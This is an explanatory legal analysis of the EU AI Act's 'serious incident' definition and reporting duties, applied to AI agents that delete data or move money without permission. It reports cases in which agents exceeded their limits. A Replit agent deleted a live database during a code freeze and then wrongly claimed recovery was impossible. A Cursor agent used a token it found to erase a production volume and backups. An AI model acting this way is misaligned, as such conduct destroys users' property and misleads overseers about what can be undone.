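# Whether unauthorized transactions and data deletion by AI agents are "serious incidents" under the EU AI Act

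## What the definition says and who must report

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It requires certain companies to report "serious incidents" to the authorities, a term that Article 3(49) defines by four kinds of harm. The definition is easy to apply to a diagnostic tool that misses a tumour, but harder to apply to AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as running commands or making payments, with little human direction.

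The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" more broadly than it imposes the duty to report one, so an event can meet the definition without anyone having to report it. Suppose an accounting firm in Ghent gives an agent access to its server to tidy up old client files and tells it to delete nothing. The agent deletes four years of ledgers, and the firm has no usable backup. Nobody is hurt and no critical infrastructure is disrupted, but the firm will lose money. Whether the deletion is a serious incident and whether anyone must report it are separate questions.

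### The four harms

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act after the changes of July 2026, shows the definition unaltered. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of these harms:

- Category (a) is "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health".
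- Category (b) is "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure".
- Category (c) is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
- Category (d) is "serious harm to property or the environment".

The definition does not list money, data or privacy. To count the loss of the ledgers as a serious incident, someone would have to argue that the deleted files are property, that their loss breaches a Union-law duty protecting a fundamental right, or that critical infrastructure depended on them, which would be very unusual for an accounting firm.

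The Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reported that industry had broadly criticized it for this. The fullest official attempt to clarify them is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The Commission was due to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 and published this draft on 26 September. Its consultation notice, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which a final version should apply. On 30 May 2026 the Commission's page still offered only the draft. A final text may have followed, and anyone filing a report should check for it, because the draft is unfinished. Several of its lists end in an empty bracket where more examples should go. National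 authorities will probably rely on the Commission's guidance, but even a final version would not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what Article 3(49) means.

Categories (a), (b) and (d) all require "serious" harm, and (b) also requires the harm to be irreversible. Category (c) has no such threshold. Taken literally, it covers any breach of a protective duty, however small, although the Commission wants to count only significant, large-scale infringements. The missing threshold looks odd beside the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which lists nearly the same four harms but requires rights violations to be serious too. The Commission hopes to match the OECD's reporting framework. In a footnote, the Commission adds that assessors should judge seriousness by considering the harm's scale, scope and monetary value, although financial loss is not itself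 one of the listed harms.

For harm to health, the European Commission draws on EU guidance on medical devices and counts life-threatening illness, bodily impairment, hospitalisation, and psychological disease serious enough to disrupt daily life. An agent could cause such harm indirectly, for instance by deleting a hospital's medication records so that a patient gets the wrong drug. For harm to the environment, the Commission draws on two EU directives, on environmental liability and environmental crime, and considers how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage is. An agent confined to office software will rarely cause environmental harm that serious.

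### Incident, malfunction and cause

The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission describes it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. It describes a malfunction as a function not performing as intended, or a system falling short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The Commission does not want a strict line between the two. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

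The last example easily fits the Ghent agent, which deleted data after the firm told it to delete nothing. Its maker might argue that the agent performed as stated because the documentation warns of such mistakes. That may rebut the claim of a "malfunction", but it is a poor answer to the claim of an "incident", because a warning that something can go wrong does not make it planned. On this reading, nearly every failure by an agent is an incident, and the next question is about the harm.

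Deleting the ledgers would count as an incident more easily under other EU laws. For example, the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covers any event that compromises the availability or integrity of stored data. But the Commission states that such sectoral definitions do not apply to the AI Act. The Act also does not require anyone to report incidents that are not serious. An incident is serious only if it actually leads to one of the four harms, so if the firm restores the ledgers from a backup an hour later, the deletion is still an incident but probably not a serious one.

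The Commission proposes a but-for test for the link between incident and harm. The incident is a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. The deletion meets this test because the firm would otherwise still have its ledgers. A backup would also have prevented the loss, but the test does not require the agent's failure to be the only cause.

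The definition also covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the reading, and the patient suffers from the wrong treatment. In another, recruitment software rejects good candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates. In both cases, the system counts as an indirect cause even though a human acts between its output and the harm. An employee who clicks "approve" on a destructive command proposed by an AI agent is in much the same position as the physician.

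Paragraph 14 of the Commission's draft would limit causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and would exclude incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

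The exception in paragraph 14 covers only mistakes by users, so it does not apply when an agent ignores a clear instruction. The Ghent firm used the agent for file work, the purpose its maker sold it for, and gave it an unambiguous order, so the mistake was the agent's.

Small changes in the facts would make the case harder. If the firm had logged the agent in with an administrator's password, against the provider's instructions, the provider would call that misuse. The firm would reply that people routinely give software more access than it needs, and that the provider should have foreseen it. The instruction might instead have been to "clear out what we no longer need", which is careless but very predictable. As such accidents become better known, providers will find it harder to call new ones unexpected.

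The exception also has little basis in the Act, since Article 3(49) contains no carve-out for user error. Unlike the Commission's exception, the EU's Medical Device Regulation counts use errors due to a device's ergonomic features as incidents. A court could accept or reject the exception. In its favour, Article 9 of the AI Act bases the provider's own risk management on the same intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and it makes some sense to match the reporting duty to the risks a provider had to consider. However, the Commission names an early warning system as the first aim of reporting, and such a system should pick up uses that nobody foresaw.

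### Who has to report

Article 3(49) covers incidents with any AI system, but the AI Act's *Article 73* requires only providers of high-risk systems on the Union market to report them. A system is high-risk if Article 6 puts it under the Act's strictest rules because of the product it belongs to or its intended use. The provider is the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, which in the example is the agent's maker. The deployer is the company that uses the system in its own activities, in this case the accounting firm.

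The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, of the Member State where the incident occurred. The provider must send it immediately after establishing a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident. The limit is 10 days if a person has died, and two days for a category (b) disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of Union law that harms the shared interests of people in several Member States. A faulty update to an agent with customers across Europe might count as a widespread infringement, but the Commission applies the two-day limit only if the event is also a serious incident. A provider that does not yet know enough may file an incomplete report and complete it later.

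After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. This could be awkward for makers of agents, who can release a fix within hours and would normally want to.

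Deployers of high-risk systems have a smaller duty under Article 26(5). They must inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours, and then inform the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. A private person who uses a shopping agent at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

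Article 55(1)(c) places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty applies whether or not the product built on the model is high-risk. The draft guidance does not cover these reports.

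### Which agents are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is by being a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, lift or toy, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity check. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives examples of these uses: scoring exams, sorting CVs, scoring credit, remote biometric identification, and safety components in critical infrastructure.

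Agents that write code, book travel, buy goods or tidy up files do not appear there. Such an agent may be able to wipe a server or empty an account, but Article 6 classifies systems by product and use, not by how much damage they can do. The relevant use is the intended purpose, which the provider itself specifies. The maker of the Ghent agent sold it as an office assistant, so on any ordinary reading the agent was not a high-risk system.

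General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same agent that tidies files can also rank job applicants if asked. On a narrow reading, this ability is irrelevant, since the definition of intended purpose refers to a "specific context and conditions of use", and an agent offered for general office work has no specific purpose of sorting candidates. But sales material also counts, so on a broader reading, a company that advertises an agent as able to do any office job, and nowhere rules out recruitment, has arguably included recruitment among its purposes. The broader reading would cover a great many products, but providers could easily avoid it by excluding the Annex III uses in their instructions, and careful providers will do so.

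If a customer uses the agent for recruitment anyway, Article 25 can make the customer the provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to report serious incidents. A customer that suffered such an incident would then have to report it, perhaps without knowing that it had become a provider. A system with a listed use is not always high-risk, because Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, if the provider documents its assessment.

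The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has narrowed the route through safety components. A component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Recital 7 excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience, a description that fits most office agents fairly well. The new definition still covers, as an alternative, components whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Someone could argue that this covers an agent that controls industrial equipment, even if its provider sold it for convenience, though the recital weighs against that reading.

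These rules can treat similar failures differently. For example, two agents running on the same model could make the same mistake, with one deleting an accounting firm's ledgers and the other deleting application files from a recruitment tool. The accounting firm's loss may be worse, but Article 73 is relevant only to the second case because only that case involves a system that is likely to be high-risk.

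### The law in December 2026

The European Union published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. It postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the high-risk test of Article 6, the requirements for high-risk systems and the main duties of their providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers the deployer's duty under Article 26(5), which is in Section 3, and the fundamental rights impact assessment of Article 27. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also gives 2 December 2027 as the date for that assessment.

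Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date remained 2 August 2026. Formally, then, the duty to report serious incidents already applies.

The better view is that providers generally do not owe reports under Article 73 yet. That duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. There is also a transitional rule in Article 111(2) for high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed date. The Act applies to their operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. This rule covers an agent on sale in December 2026, if it is high-risk at all. One objection is that legislators could have listed Article 73 with the three postponed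 sections if they wanted to suspend it, and that this reading leaves it without effect for sixteen months. Recital 40, which explains the postponement, does not mention Article 73. But the objection is hard to reconcile with the transitional rule. That rule would also exempt an unchanged agent after December 2027, although agents rarely stay unchanged for long.

The Omnibus also changed where some reports will go. If the same company or group develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office is now the sole supervisor and receives the serious incident reports instead of the national authority. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain systems of financial institutions. The AI Office would normally supervise a high-risk agent that a large AI laboratory builds on its own model, while the national authority would still supervise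 a start-up's agent built on another company's model.

Latham & Watkins put the fine for failing to report at up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Those amounts come from Article 99(4), which lists the provisions it covers and does not name Article 73. Article 73 is covered indirectly, because the list includes the provider's obligations under Article 16, and these include having a quality management system with procedures for reporting serious incidents. The European Union has removed this doubt for systems under the AI Office, which can impose fines at that level for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, whether or not Article 99(4) lists it.

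Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. If the Ghent firm lost its ledgers today, the maker of the agent would not have to report the loss under Article 73. Only the provider of the underlying model might have to report to the AI Office, and only if that model has systemic risk.

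## When a coding agent deletes a company's data

The Ghent firm is fictional, but real companies have had similar accidents. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, this happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, and after Lemkin had given it eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually.

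The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when its credentials failed. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, described 30 hours of chaos, during which PocketOS believed it had lost three months of reservations.

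PocketOS got its data back. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fires and hardware failures, and it restored the database within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. Railway's Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again "with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described it as apparently complete.

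Neither case has a reported link to the EU, and coding agents are usually not high-risk, so nobody had to report either deletion under Article 73. Both cases are still good tests of the definition of "serious incident", because the only obvious harm was to data and the business that relied on it.

### Are data property?

The Act does not say whether a company's files are property under category (d). On the broad reading they are, because a customer database is an asset that a company builds, protects and can sell, and losing it may cost far more than losing physical equipment. EU law also recognizes property that is not physical. Article 17 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, although deleting a copy of a file does not remove the copyright in it.

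Supporters of the broad reading can also cite the OECD, whose public monitor automatically collects and classifies news reports about AI incidents. The OECD's entry on the first case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, lists harm to "property and business operations". Its entry on the second, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "harm to property and communities". The Commission wants to align its reporting with the OECD's framework, so these labels might seem to support the broad reading.

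These classifications are weak evidence. An AI system wrote the reasons for both, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. The Replit entry mentions "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The reason given in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* even places the loss of a website's data in a "critical infrastructure context". Both companies' entries use the label "Economic/Property", which does not separate damaged property from lost money.

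Even a carefully classified OECD incident may not be a serious incident under the AI Act. The OECD's definition of an ordinary incident covers harm to property even when the harm is not serious, and it also covers harm to "communities", which category (d) does not mention.

The best evidence for the narrow reading is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It entitles people to compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Article 6 lists the types of damage that count, including damage to property in point (b) and "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes" in point (c). If property already included data, point (c) would seem unnecessary. The EU adopted this directive in the same year as the AI Act, so its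 legislators knew to mention data explicitly when they wanted to cover it.

The directive may list data separately for another reason. It allows claims for damaged property that someone uses partly for work, but it excludes data with any professional use. According to recital 22, this stricter rule is meant to prevent too many lawsuits. The drafters needed a separate entry to impose it, whether or not they considered data to be property. The two laws also have different purposes. The AI Act's reporting duty serves as an early warning system, so it can be broader than a directive that makes manufacturers pay, which needs tight limits.

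Recital 20 weakens this reply. It says people should be compensated for damage to property "but also for destruction or corruption of data", citing the growing value of intangible assets. This wording seems to add data to the ordinary idea of property, and the AI Act contains no similar addition.

The Commission's draft guidance also fits the narrow reading better. Its paragraph on property refers to repair, replacement, purchase price and effects on "surrounding areas", which suit buildings and machines. The draft does mention lost records, but under critical infrastructure. It does not exclude data from property, and a court could still include it, but the current texts somewhat favour the narrow reading.

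A lawyer might try to avoid the problem by arguing that wiping a disk damages the disk itself, which is property. That is plausible if the company owns the disk and the deletion makes it unusable. But a wiped disk normally still works, and a company like PocketOS keeps its data on its host's equipment, so any damage would be to somebody else's property.

Whether data count as property also affects how to treat the money a company loses while its data are unavailable. Lawyers call a financial loss "pure economic loss" if it does not follow from injury to a person or damage to a thing. Under recital 24 of the directive, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability. If PocketOS's database was property, any income the company lost during the outage followed from damage to property. Otherwise, the lost income was pure economic loss, and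 it is hard to see how category (d) would cover it. The directive does not control the meaning of the AI Act, but it shows that EU legislators can protect property without protecting every financial interest.

### When is the loss serious?

Even if data are property, the harm must be serious. In paragraph 27 of its draft, the European Commission considers damage serious if it leaves a thing unusable for its intended purpose. It also lists permanence, the effect on people's livelihood or quality of life, ripple effects, and cultural or historical significance, which matters in neither case.

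Both databases lost their intended use at first because the bookings and contacts they held were gone. But the words "no longer" suggest that the loss must last longer than an outage. Permanence, a separate factor, depends on whether the owner can restore the property to its former state, as Lemkin and PocketOS both could. Similarly, under recital 20 of the Product Liability Directive, deleting data does not automatically cause a material loss if the victim can retrieve the data at no cost, for instance from a backup.

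The PocketOS deletion affected livelihoods and other businesses more than the Replit deletion did. Rental companies relied on PocketOS's software for reservations and new customer sign-ups, so the deletion disrupted businesses that had never used the agent. In the Replit case, Lemkin had spent only nine days building the app, and no comparable effect on outside businesses is known. A longer outage at PocketOS could have threatened small rental firms, and the draft does not require every factor to support a finding of serious harm. But the data was restored in little more than a day, so PocketOS's loss was probably not serious harm to property, and the Replit deletion is even less likely to qualify.

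Whether a deletion counts as a serious incident therefore depends heavily on luck. If Railway had kept no offsite backups, the agent's action would have been the same, but three months of PocketOS's reservations might have been lost for good, and the case for serious harm would have been much stronger. The Act's definition requires actual harm, which is unfortunate for an early warning system, because an authority could learn as much from a deletion that someone reversed as from a permanent one.

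The timing of the assessment also matters. During the first day, PocketOS had good reason to think its data were gone, and the Replit agent's false answer about recovery might have persuaded a less persistent user to stop looking. The usual 15-day limit leaves enough time to check for backups in most cases, but a provider should not rely on the agent's answer about what is recoverable.

The Commission also says that the amount of damage, the repair cost or the reduction in value is not decisive, but should "in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". This minimum is easy to apply to a delivery van but not to a customer database, which usually has no purchase price because the company built it up over years.

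Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent corrupts such a database and the company pays €6,000 to repair it. Whether the repair passes the 5% test depends on what replaces the missing price:

| Possible substitute for the purchase price | Invented amount | 5% of that amount | Does €6,000 exceed it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Price the company paid for the data | €0 | €0 | Yes |
| One year of database hosting | €600 | €30 | Yes |
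| Price a buyer would offer for the data | €50,000 | €2,500 | Yes |
| Staff time spent building the database | €200,000 | €10,000 | No |

The first two options make the test almost meaningless, because nearly any repair would pass. Market value is closer to a purchase price, but many databases have no market, and privacy law may prevent a company from selling one that contains customers' details. The cost of building the database is easier to estimate, but it can be high even if the data are out of date and nearly worthless.

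The choice matters less if the data cannot be recovered, because the company has lost the whole value of the database, which is more than 5% on any sensible measure. The test is hardest to apply when a company recovers its data at some expense, as may often happen after an agent's mistake. The Commission could fix this by using replacement cost for property without a purchase price, or by saying that the minimum does not apply to data.

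### Critical infrastructure and the Kiro case

Category (b) concerns the disruption of critical infrastructure, so the argument about property does not apply to it. The Act uses the definition of critical infrastructure in the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which covers assets, facilities, networks and systems, or parts of them, that are "necessary for the provision of an essential service".

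Paragraph 21 of the European Commission's draft lists the loss of essential records as a form of irreversible disruption if nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them. Its examples are patient data, civil registries and financial transactions. An agent that deleted such records could cause irreversible disruption without damaging any equipment. Losing restorable records would not count, and neither would losing most companies' contact lists, since no essential service depends on them.

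A disputed case at Amazon shows that much depends on which part of a system fails. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, were using its coding agent Kiro. According to a Financial Times report cited in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment", which led to an outage that reportedly lasted 13 hours. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) called it an "AWS regional outage", which suggests that a whole region of Amazon's cloud failed.

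Amazon describes a much smaller interruption, which affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on cloud services, in one of 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* also mentions only Cost Explorer, in one region of mainland China, so Amazon's account of the scale is probably right.

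Cloud computing can be critical infrastructure, and EU law treats it as part of the digital infrastructure sector. But a failure inside a major cloud provider disrupts critical infrastructure under the definition only if the affected asset, or part of one, is necessary for an essential service. A hospital can treat patients without a chart of its cloud spending, but it may be unable to if an agent deletes the storage that holds its records. On Amazon's account, Kiro did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible because the service came back. The location, outside the EU, would also rule out a report under Article 73.

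Amazon also blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Under the Commission's but-for test, if Kiro's deletion caused the outage, it remains a cause even if another tool could have done the same. The claim of user error is more relevant, because paragraph 14 of the draft would exclude unexpected errors by users. But Amazon made Kiro and employed the people using it, so it would have some difficulty arguing that the excessive permissions were an outsider's unforeseeable mistake.

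### Infrastructure incidents that providers need not report

An event can fall under category (b) and still not require a report under Article 73. In paragraphs 56 to 60 of its draft, the European Commission explains that other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties for some high-risk systems. For these systems, Article 73 requires reports only of category (c) infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission applies this limit to the infrastructure systems in Annex III, which cover digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity.

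Suppose a high-risk system that manages a power grid irretrievably deletes the operating records, and the operator has to cut off a city for two days. This could fall under category (b), but the Commission would not require a report under the AI Act. It would require one if the system had chosen which homes to cut off using a proxy for household income, because that choice could violate the right to non-discrimination.

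The authorities would still learn of the blackout. Under the NIS2 Directive, operators must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. These reports go to cybersecurity authorities or response teams, which may focus more on restoring the service than on why the AI system failed.

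The Commission's reading of the exception is also open to challenge. Article 73(9) applies the exception to providers that are themselves subject to equivalent reporting duties, while the Commission's draft puts more emphasis on the system and its sector. A software company that sells an AI system to a water utility may have no NIS2 duty of its own, even though the utility does. That company would still have to report a category (b) incident under the Act's wording, but the draft's wording seems to exempt it.

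The Act's wording should prevail, and it fits better with another part of the Commission's draft. Under paragraph 18, a provider may learn that a customer has reported a severe disruption under NIS2. The provider should treat the disruption as a serious incident if its AI system caused it and it is irreversible. That advice would be much less useful if the customer's report always replaced the provider's.

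### If the data belong to a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Porto uses a coding agent to move its patient records to a new server. The agent deletes the records and every backup. Surgeons postpone operations, and doctors have to ask patients about their allergies and medication. One unconscious patient cannot answer, receives an antibiotic she is allergic to, and ends up in intensive care.

This event could fall under category (b). Healthcare is an essential service, the threat to patients makes the disruption serious, and patient data are one of the Commission's examples of essential records. If the hospital cannot reconstruct the data, the disruption is also irreversible. For a system subject to the reporting duty, the Commission wants an initial report within two days, even if nobody yet knows whether the loss is permanent.

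The patient's reaction could also bring the event under category (a). A doctor chose the drug, but indirect harm counts, and the doctor would probably have chosen a different drug if the records had been available. The agent's maker might object that doctors should have used an emergency procedure for missing records, but their failure to do so would only be a second cause. The danger is also easy to foresee when a patient is unconscious.

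The maker of an ordinary coding agent would still not have to report any of this under Article 73. The hospital might have to notify authorities under NIS2, and the deletion could also be a personal data breach. If the AI system were itself a medical device, Article 73 would again require reports only for infringements of fundamental rights, because the medical device rules have their own reporting system.

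Now suppose the hosting company finds an intact copy of the hospital's data three days later, as Railway did for PocketOS. The disruption is no longer irreversible, so category (b) probably does not apply. The patient's allergic reaction still counts under category (a).

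## When an agent spends or moves money without permission

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He did not ask it to buy any. According to his article, which NZ Herald republished, he had logged Operator in to grocery delivery services, which gave it access to his saved credit cards. A few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator reported $19.68, but the total was $31.43, made up of $13.19 for the eggs, a tip and four kinds of fee. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the same total.

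OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase and admitted that this safeguard had failed. AARP, an American organization for older people, reports that ChatGPT's later agent mode asks before buying anything and that OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers.

Well-documented cases of larger losses are hard to find. The best known involves Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency agent built by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. In February 2026 a stranger on X asked it for a small donation. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about a thousand times as many. The article values the transferred tokens at roughly $250,000, while OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. The recipient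 could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, the tokens were a gift from strangers and not part of the $50,000 that Pash had put in, so it is unclear how much he lost.

Other evidence is weaker still. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, but trading was its job, and the problem was mostly that it traded badly. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major US banks had detected agents inside customers' accounts, including some that were apparently acting independently of their users' instructions. She gave no figure for losses, and Morgan Stanley told her it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

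### Is lost money harm to property?

If money is property, a large enough loss could fall under category (d). Most people would count their savings among the things they own. Article 17 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects lawfully acquired possessions, and the Court of Justice applied it to bank deposits in *Ledra Advertising* (2016), though it found that the losses of depositors in Cypriot banks did not violate their right to property. It would also be odd if an agent harmed property when it caused someone to burn €10,000 in banknotes, but not when it sent the same sum to a stranger.

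The draft guidance offers some support for counting financial loss as harm. Its first factor for serious harm to property is "economic impact", and its footnote on seriousness mentions monetary value. In one of the European Commission's examples of indirect harm, a credit scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, so a lender refuses them a loan, though there is no injury or physical damage.

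None of this is strong evidence. Monetary value helps to show how serious a harm is, but not whether it is one of the four harms, and the Commission attached the footnote to its passage on health. The credit example has no stated category and may well belong under (c), where the Commission lists credit scoring that excludes people from certain regions or neighbourhoods. The Charter mainly protects owners against public authorities, and the draft never cites Article 17. A claim based on the right to property itself would fit more naturally under (c), but the claimant would then need to show that somebody breached an obligation under Union law, which a loss alone does not prove.

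The argument against treating unauthorized transactions as harm to property starts from the draft's test for property, which covers repair, loss of use and purchase price. Money that leaves an account passes to somebody else undamaged, and the owner may have received something in return, as Fowler received his eggs. EU liability law also often treats pure economic loss separately from damage to property, as the Product Liability Directive does. And if a bad purchase were harm to property, a bad investment made on an AI system's advice would be too, and category (d) would cover much of ordinary commerce.

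The narrow reading is therefore better for bad purchases. It is less convincing when an agent sends money to a stranger for nothing in return, because the owner has then lost an asset outright. A court could distinguish between these cases, although the draft does not.

### Three invented cases

Whether such losses would be serious is a separate question. Assume for the moment that money is property, and consider three invented cases:

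- A woman with €3,000 in her account asks an agent to compare grocery prices, and it buys €30 of groceries.
- A six-person joinery with €50,000 in its account asks an agent to reorder €4,000 of oak. The agent adds a zero and pays €40,000.
- A couple ask an agent to compare savings accounts. It transfers all their savings, €62,000, to a fraudulent website.

The 5% minimum is hard to apply to money, which has no purchase price other than its face value. If the property is the €30 that the agent spent, the loss is 100%, and any loss of money would pass the test. It makes more sense to compare the loss with the balance of the account it came from.

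| Factor in the draft guidance | €30 of groceries | €40,000 of oak | €62,000 of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can no longer use the money as intended | Only €30 of it | Yes, €36,000 too much is gone | Yes, all of it |
| Loss exceeds 5% of the account | No (1%) | Yes (72%) | Yes (100%) |
| Loss affects livelihood or quality of life | No | Yes, if the firm cannot pay wages | Yes |
| Loss is permanent | Perhaps, but trivial | Depends on the supplier | Depends on the bank and the police |
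| Loss has ripple effects | No | Possibly, if other bills go unpaid | Probably few |

The groceries are not a serious incident on any reading. The joinery's case is less clear-cut than the percentages suggest, because the firm now owns a large amount of oak. The harm is probably not serious if the supplier takes most of the oak back for a small fee, but it probably is if the firm goes bankrupt first. The couple's loss would be serious on almost every factor, so their case depends on whether money is property. Even if it is not, category (a) could apply if the loss caused a psychological disease serious enough to disrupt daily life, since indirect harm counts.

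None of the three cases would lead to a report under Article 73, even once the high-risk rules apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk if it judges creditworthiness, and none of these agents does.

### Getting the money back

Under the EU's current payment rules, a bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Ashurst, a law firm, notes that a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, and considers liability for an agent's unauthorized payments a central legal risk.

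It is often unclear whether the payer consented. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, gives the example of a UK user who grants an agent a budget of £100 a month. The user has approved the budget but no particular payment, so it is hard to say which payments are unauthorized. Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the problem as an authorized agent producing "an unauthorised outcome".

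Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorized the payee, the amount and the timing, and can prove it. By that test, the couple have the best claim, since they asked for a comparison and authorized no transfer. The woman's claim over the groceries is similar, though hardly worth pursuing. The joinery chose the supplier and wanted oak, so it can dispute only the amount. In each case, the bank may reply that the customer gave the agent access. Current EU rules make customers bear losses they cause through gross negligence with their login details.

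It may also be difficult to prove that a user didn't authorize a transaction. Several US banks told Mills that they often cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's actions in an account. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes an identity verification executive who says that US banks treat a purchase by an authorized agent as the user's responsibility, even when the agent bought the wrong thing.

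A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the current law, but it is not yet in force. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to the Council voting results checked in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The Portugal Brief gives the date as 5 November. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so it is unlikely to apply before late 2028.

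The regulation will help in some of these cases. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* states that a payment which a fraudster initiates or changes will count as unauthorized. That would cover a criminal who takes over an agent and makes it pay. It fits the couple's case less well, because their own agent initiated the transfer after a website deceived it. A separate refund right covers consumers manipulated by a fraudster posing as their bank, but The Portugal Brief points out that it does not cover fraudsters who pose as someone else, such as an investment adviser.

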